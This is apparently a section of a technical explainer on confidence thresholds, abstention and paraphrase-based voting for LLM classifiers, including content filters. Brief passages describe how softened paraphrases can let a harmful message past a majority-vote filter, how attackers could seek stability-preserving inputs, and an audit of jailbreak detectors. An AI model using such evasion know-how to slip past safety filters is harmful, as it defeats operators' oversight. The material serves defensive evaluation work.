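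Confidence estimates that took more computation didn't help. Averaging ten runs with small parts of the network randomly switched off gave almost the same results as one run. With a target error rate of 5%, a single run answered 88.5% of the questions, while an average of five separately trained versions answered 23.8%. Those five versions used the same training method with different random seeds, and their accuracy ranged from 52% to 92%. The main model was therefore close to the best that the method produced, and another team using the same method could get a much worse classifier.

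### How far the X-ray result carries

Sadanandan and Behzadan also checked whether a threshold still worked on new questions. They chose one on a random half of the data, applied it to the other half, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The error rate was 0.6% and the flip rate 1.6%, but coverage was only 21%, or about 90 answers per split. This is good evidence for a very strict threshold, but not for the one at 80% coverage, which withholds far fewer answers.

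They repeated the study with a second model, LLaVA-RAD-7B. After similar training, its entropy predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.83 on 732 of the questions. Before that training, the AUROC was higher, at 0.95, but the model was much less useful, answering "yes" to 89.6% of the questions. A model that nearly always answers "yes" rarely flips, and the few answers that do flip are the ones with the lowest confidence, so entropy separates them easily from the rest. The researchers warn that a clinically useless model can therefore have a high AUROC for flips. An operator should check it alongside accuracy, the flip rate and how often each label appears.

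As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated this combined test of errors and flips on a text-only LLM classifier. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) has one of the closest results. It used RoBERTa, a much smaller language model than today's LLMs, to classify sentiment with three labels. Withholding labels with confidence below 0.6 removed 14% of 5,000 texts and raised accuracy from 82.2% to 88.9%. Of the withheld labels, 41.3% were correct. This result covers only errors, so it doesn't show how many flips the threshold would remove.

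The X-ray figures may not carry over to text. In the X-ray study, rewording changed the question but not the image, whereas rewording a message changes the evidence itself. Also, an LLM wrote the paraphrases, and a clinician individually reviewed a paraphrase for only 28 of the 861 questions.

### When an answer becomes an abstention

The 5.7% flip rate appears to count every change of label under a paraphrase, even if the threshold would have withheld the new label. In use, the threshold applies to each message as worded, so two people who send equivalent messages can get the same label, opposite labels, or one label and one abstention.

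Suppose the filter answers only if the margin is at least 2 in either direction, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88, and a message has a margin of 2.1 for "safe". Rewording shifts the margin at random with a standard deviation of 1, as in the simple model of flips described earlier. The filter would answer "unsafe" only if the margin fell by at least 4.1, which happens in about one in 50,000 rewordings. But the margin falls by more than 0.1, enough for the filter to withhold its answer, in 46% of rewordings.

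| Original margin | Opposite label, no threshold | Opposite label, threshold of 2 | Answer becomes an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.8% | 0.002% | 46% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | under 0.001% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.003% | under 0.001% | 2.3% |

The threshold has almost eliminated contradictory labels, but the outcome for the first message now changes far more often. A message just below the threshold, with a margin of 1.9, gets no label at first, but 46% of its rewordings would get one.

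If the standard deviation is 3, some contradictions remain. The message with a margin of 2.1 would get the opposite label 8.6% of the time, compared with 24% without a threshold, and the classifier would abstain on it 40% of the time.

A study of a classifier that can abstain should therefore report two rates:

contradiction rate = pairs with two different labels / all pairs

answer-to-abstain rate = pairs in which exactly one label is withheld / all pairs

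Almost any classifier can look stable by contradiction rate alone if it withholds nearly every answer, because few labels are left to contradict each other. Contradictions and abstentions also do different harm. In the earlier example of a clinic's filter, a contradiction could leave an urgent message in the routine queue, while an abstention only makes that patient wait for someone to read the message. The wait is usually better, but it is still unequal treatment.

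An operator can reduce these changes by setting the threshold at a confidence value that few items score near. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* uses 0.6 because it lay in a natural dip in the distribution of scores, between the confident and the doubtful labels. A threshold chosen this way may conflict with one based on costs or a target error rate.

### Letting paraphrases vote

The direct test works like this:

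1. Classify the original item.
2. Have an LLM write k paraphrases of it.
3. Discard any paraphrase that fails a check on its meaning.
4. Classify the remaining paraphrases with the same instruction.
5. Count how often each label appears, including the label for the original.
6. Return the most common label if its share is high enough, and abstain otherwise.

Checking agreement across paraphrases needs only the labels, so it works with services that hide their probabilities. *Just rephrase it!* (Yang and Chen, 2024) proposes it for such services, using the similarity of the answers to several rewordings as a measure of confidence. This improved calibration over the paper's baseline.

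The share of votes required makes a large difference. The next table uses six wordings (the original and five paraphrases) and a standard deviation of 1, and assumes the wordings shift the margin independently.

| Average margin of the item | Answers if all six must agree | Answers if five of six must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 41% |
| 1 | 35% | 76% |
| 2 | 87% | 99% |

If at least five of the six wordings must agree, an item with an average margin of zero still gets an answer 22% of the time, even though each label is equally likely. Requiring all six to agree nearly prevents this, but it also withholds 13% of the answers to items with an average margin of 2. With only six wordings, there is no threshold between these two.

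In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) used agreement across paraphrases to decide when a model should decline to answer questions about images. More consistent answers were more often right. Some wrong answers had high confidence but low consistency, so the researchers could use agreement to identify errors that confidence missed. Agreement was most useful on unfamiliar questions, where about 40% of the remaining answers were still wrong after the researchers withheld the least confident half.

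The method worked even though many of the rewordings were not true paraphrases. A small model took the image and the first answer as input and generated new questions that should have that answer. This makes sense when the answers are specific, such as "a red umbrella". It would fail for a yes/no classifier, because many unrelated questions about an image have the answer "yes".

### What the votes cost and what they add

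With five paraphrases, the direct test takes seven model calls per message: one to write all the paraphrases and six to classify the original and its paraphrases. Checking each paraphrase separately adds five more. At 10,000 messages a day, that is 70,000 or 120,000 calls instead of 10,000. The paraphrasing call is also slower than the others because the model generates about five times as much text as the original message, while a classification may need only one token.

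A simpler way to use those calls is to run the identical prompt several times. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) compared this with paraphrasing, using equal numbers of answers, on six benchmarks, including one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned before each answer, and the most common answer became the final answer. Voting across paraphrases raised accuracy by 1.8 points over a single call (95% interval 0.9 to 2.7) and beat repeated runs on five of the six benchmarks.

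Votes differed on 27.4% of questions with paraphrases, 22.8% with identical prompts and 37.8% with typing errors. Typing errors produced the most disagreement but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that disagreement is most useful when the meaning stays intact. They acknowledge that a gain of one or two points may not justify two to six times the cost. The system always gave an answer, so the study doesn't show how well disagreement would work as a reason to abstain.

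Voting doesn't always improve accuracy. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues found that the majority answer across paraphrases was less accurate than the answer to the original question for 12 of their 13 models. This may be partly because their models always picked the most probable token, which left no sampling randomness for voting to average out. Kozodoi and colleagues compared voting with a single answer drawn partly at random, so voting also averaged out that randomness.

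Another method needs only one call, in which the model writes paraphrases and then answers. Faghih and colleagues tested this on obscure factual questions from SimpleQA and report that six of seven models gave more correct answers. However, most of the models also attempted questions they would otherwise have declined, which makes the method worse for a system that is supposed to withhold doubtful answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

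### Bad paraphrases cause needless abstentions

Suppose each paraphrase has a 3% chance of changing the correct label, and the classifier always labels the text it is given correctly. With five paraphrases, a rule that requires all labels to agree withholds 14% of clear answers. A rule that allows one label to differ withholds less than 1%. The stricter rule therefore needs paraphrases that change the correct label much less often.

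Paraphrases can also be too similar to the original. If the model changes only a word or two each time, the labels will nearly always agree, and the operator learns little about whether other people's wordings would change the label. Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original to avoid this.

Using paraphrases is a particular problem for content filters because a model asked to reword an insult or a threat may soften it or refuse. The paraphrases then look safer than the message the user sent. If the filter labels the original "unsafe" and four softened versions "safe", a majority vote lets the message through. Abstaining whenever the filter labels any wording "unsafe" would avoid this, but would send more harmless messages to reviewers.

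### Errors on which every wording agrees

Voting can't catch errors like the coded insult described earlier, which the filter labels safe in every wording that keeps the code word. An operator who treats six matching labels as independent evidence would be far too confident, because all six come from the same model and reflect the same gap in its knowledge.

Even different models share such errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four models from different families answer the same questions and kept only the unanimous answers. On the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, all four agreed 85% of the time, and 99.5% of those answers were right. But only 76.9% of the unanimous answers were right on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and only 70.2% on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro. One model's answers to paraphrases of a question would probably share even more errors than the answers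 of four different models.

### Averaging scores instead of counting labels

A vote across wordings gives a margin of 0.1 the same weight as a margin of 5. An operator who can see the scores could instead average them across the wordings and apply a single threshold to the average.

Averaging scores across paraphrases reduces their random variation. If an item has an average margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2, a single wording falls below the threshold 16% of the time. The mean of six independent wordings has a standard deviation of about 0.41 and falls below only 0.7% of the time, so fewer answers would become abstentions. The real gain is probably smaller, because paraphrases of one message share its tone and many of its words, and averaging can't remove a shift they all share.

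The clearest comparison of voting and averaging comes from image classifiers. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* made six mild changes to each image, such as a slight blur or rotation, and measured how often the label stayed the same. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, this agreement detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the confidence from one run. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, agreement detected errors no better than chance, while the margin still had an AUROC of 0.77.

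Averaging confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of an image did better, with an AUROC of 0.94 for 14 other networks, compared with 0.92 for a single run. The paper's explanation is that averaging can improve the estimate of how likely a label is to be right, while agreement only adds a noisier measure of the same thing.

Agreement was much more useful when someone had deliberately altered images to mislead the classifier. At the smallest alteration tested, agreement separated altered from normal images with an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC for confidence was 0.37, so altered images tended to get higher confidence than normal ones. Rewording might expose attacks on a text filter in a similar way, but the image result doesn't establish that. An attacker who knew about the check could also search for inputs whose classification stays stable, though attacks that did this in the image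 tests succeeded much less often.

The averaging method can also change whether the filter withholds an answer. The guard model described earlier gave two harmless refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. Averaging the scores gives 0.70, while averaging the margins gives a confidence of 0.85 because the very high score counts for more on that scale. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter would withhold the answer under the first method and accept it under the second.

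A plain mean can also favour one label, as it did when Pinneri and Louizos used it to train guard models. Their more cautious target is a percentile chosen by how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which ignores those outliers. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th, and if the scores are evenly spread, it is the 40th. They used this rule only in training, but an operator could test it on live scores.

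### Trying withheld questions again

Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, used paraphrases only for questions that a system had already declined to answer. The system wrote ten paraphrases of each question, averaged its confidence in each candidate answer, and gave the answer with the highest average if that average was above the original threshold. The aim was to answer more questions without making more errors than a lower threshold would.

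Averaging reduced error very little on the kind of questions the model had been trained on. It scored 0.29 on a measure that adds up the reduction in error, in percentage points, over thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. That is about 0.006 points per threshold. On ten other datasets, the results ranged from a gain of about 0.4 points per threshold to a small loss. Without averaging, at a threshold of 0.5, the system withheld answers to 3,411 questions of the kind it had been trained on. Averaging allowed it to answer 277 of them.

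They also tried using the highest confidence among the ten paraphrases instead of the mean, which answered more questions but raised the error rate considerably. The simple model of flips explains the extra errors. If an item's margin has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten margins is about 1.5 on average, which is a confidence of 0.82. The method can therefore assign fairly high confidence to an answer that is effectively a coin toss.

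Varshney and Baral's study is now useful mainly for how it compares methods. They compared the error after retrying with the error from a lower confidence threshold at the same coverage. Without that comparison, almost any method that answers more questions can look like an improvement. The size of the study's gains is weak evidence about a current LLM classifier, because its model, BERT-mini, had 11 million parameters and picked answers out of a passage.

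### Calibrating a guard on harmless paraphrases

Paraphrases can also help set the threshold. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (ICML 2026), Punjabi audited five classifiers that detect attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The audit started from 150 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that look dangerous. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases of these prompts. Because the prompts look dangerous, the rates on ordinary messages would probably be much lower. The reported figures are rejection rates, so they don't measure how often rewording changed a classifier's answer.

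Punjabi's remedy, Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration, sets a separate threshold for each prompt to limit how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. It assumes that a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to get the highest danger score. In the simplest rule of this kind, a system writes 19 paraphrases of a prompt and blocks the prompt only if it scores higher than all of them. If the assumption holds, a harmless prompt has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, so the rule blocks at most 5% of harmless prompts. With only five paraphrases, the limit can't go below 1 in 6, or about 17%. A second version calculates the threshold in advance on separate data, which makes it easier to use in a live system.

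The guarantee needs no access to the classifier's internals, but it depends on the assumption that prompts and their paraphrases are exchangeable. An LLM's paraphrases may be more formal or more fluent than what users write, which may affect the scores. If the assumption held, the original prompt should have landed at every rank about equally often, apart from ties. This did not happen for any of the five classifiers in the audit, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

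A limit on false alarms also doesn't ensure that the classifier catches harmful prompts. The simple rule above would usually miss a harmful prompt whose paraphrases are just as harmful, because there is no reason to expect the prompt to score higher than they do.

### Paraphrasing only the close calls

Most items have margins large enough that five paraphrases would probably all get the same label. A two-stage design saves those calls:

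1. Classify every item once.
2. Answer at once if the margin is above an upper cut-off.
3. Abstain at once if it is below a lower cut-off.
4. Paraphrase the items in between, average their margins or count their labels, and then answer or abstain.

The imaginary filter from the previous section made 1,000 decisions, which fell into five bands by confidence. It could answer items in the top three bands immediately, withhold answers in the lowest band, and paraphrase only the 200 items in the fourth. With five paraphrases per item, this would take 2,200 calls, compared with 7,000 if it paraphrased every item.

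The fourth band has 164 right labels and 36 wrong ones. If the wordings agree on 130 of the right labels and 12 of the wrong ones, the filter would answer 742 items with 34 errors, an error rate of 4.6%. That would meet a 5% target at 74% coverage, compared with 60% if it withheld the whole band. But a slightly lower confidence threshold might do the same with no extra calls, so the operator should compare the two at equal coverage.

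*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* offers a way to choose the upper cut-off without labelled data. With two labels, an operator could take 199 real items, write five paraphrases of each, record each item's largest fall in margin, and use the 190th smallest of these falls as the cut-off. If future items and paraphrases resemble these, at most 5% of all future items will both have a margin above the cut-off and flip under a similar set of five paraphrases. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, the limit held in all 84 runs.

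That 5% is a share of all items. If only 60% of items are above the cut-off, up to 8.3% of those could flip. The cut-off depends heavily on the size of the shifts. In the simple model, if the shifts have a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is about 2.3, or a confidence of 0.91. With a standard deviation of 3, it is about 7, or a confidence of 0.999, and the system would have to paraphrase most of its items.

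Catching the few flips that occur at larger margins can require a much wider abstention band. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) studied text classifiers whose labels changed because the server grouped requests differently, without any rewording. Labels changed for 30.6% of items with a margin below 0.01 but for only 0.18% of those with a margin of at least 0.25. But catching 95% of the changes required flagging every item with a margin below 0.46. Labels changed about twice as often with five labels as with two, so an operator shouldn't reuse a band from a two-label task for one with more labels.

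Rewording may also push scores mostly towards one label, as irrelevant text did in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*. If only "yes" answers flip, half of a band centred on zero needlessly withholds "no" answers that never change. If the shift is large, the band may also miss some of the "yes" answers that flip. The operator should therefore measure how far rewording moves scores towards the other label, separately for "yes" and "no" answers, and set a cut-off for each.

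This design misses any flip in answers above the upper cut-off. In the X-ray study, 39 of the 104 questions whose answers flipped were in the most confident 80%, so a system that paraphrased only the other 20% would have missed them. It would also miss confident errors that stay the same under every wording. Rewording can also move an item's confidence across a cut-off, so some items will be answered at once in one wording and paraphrased or withheld in another.

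An operator can estimate how many flips the design misses by paraphrasing a random sample of the items it answers immediately. If none of 299 sampled items flips, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all immediately answered items would flip under at least one similar paraphrase.
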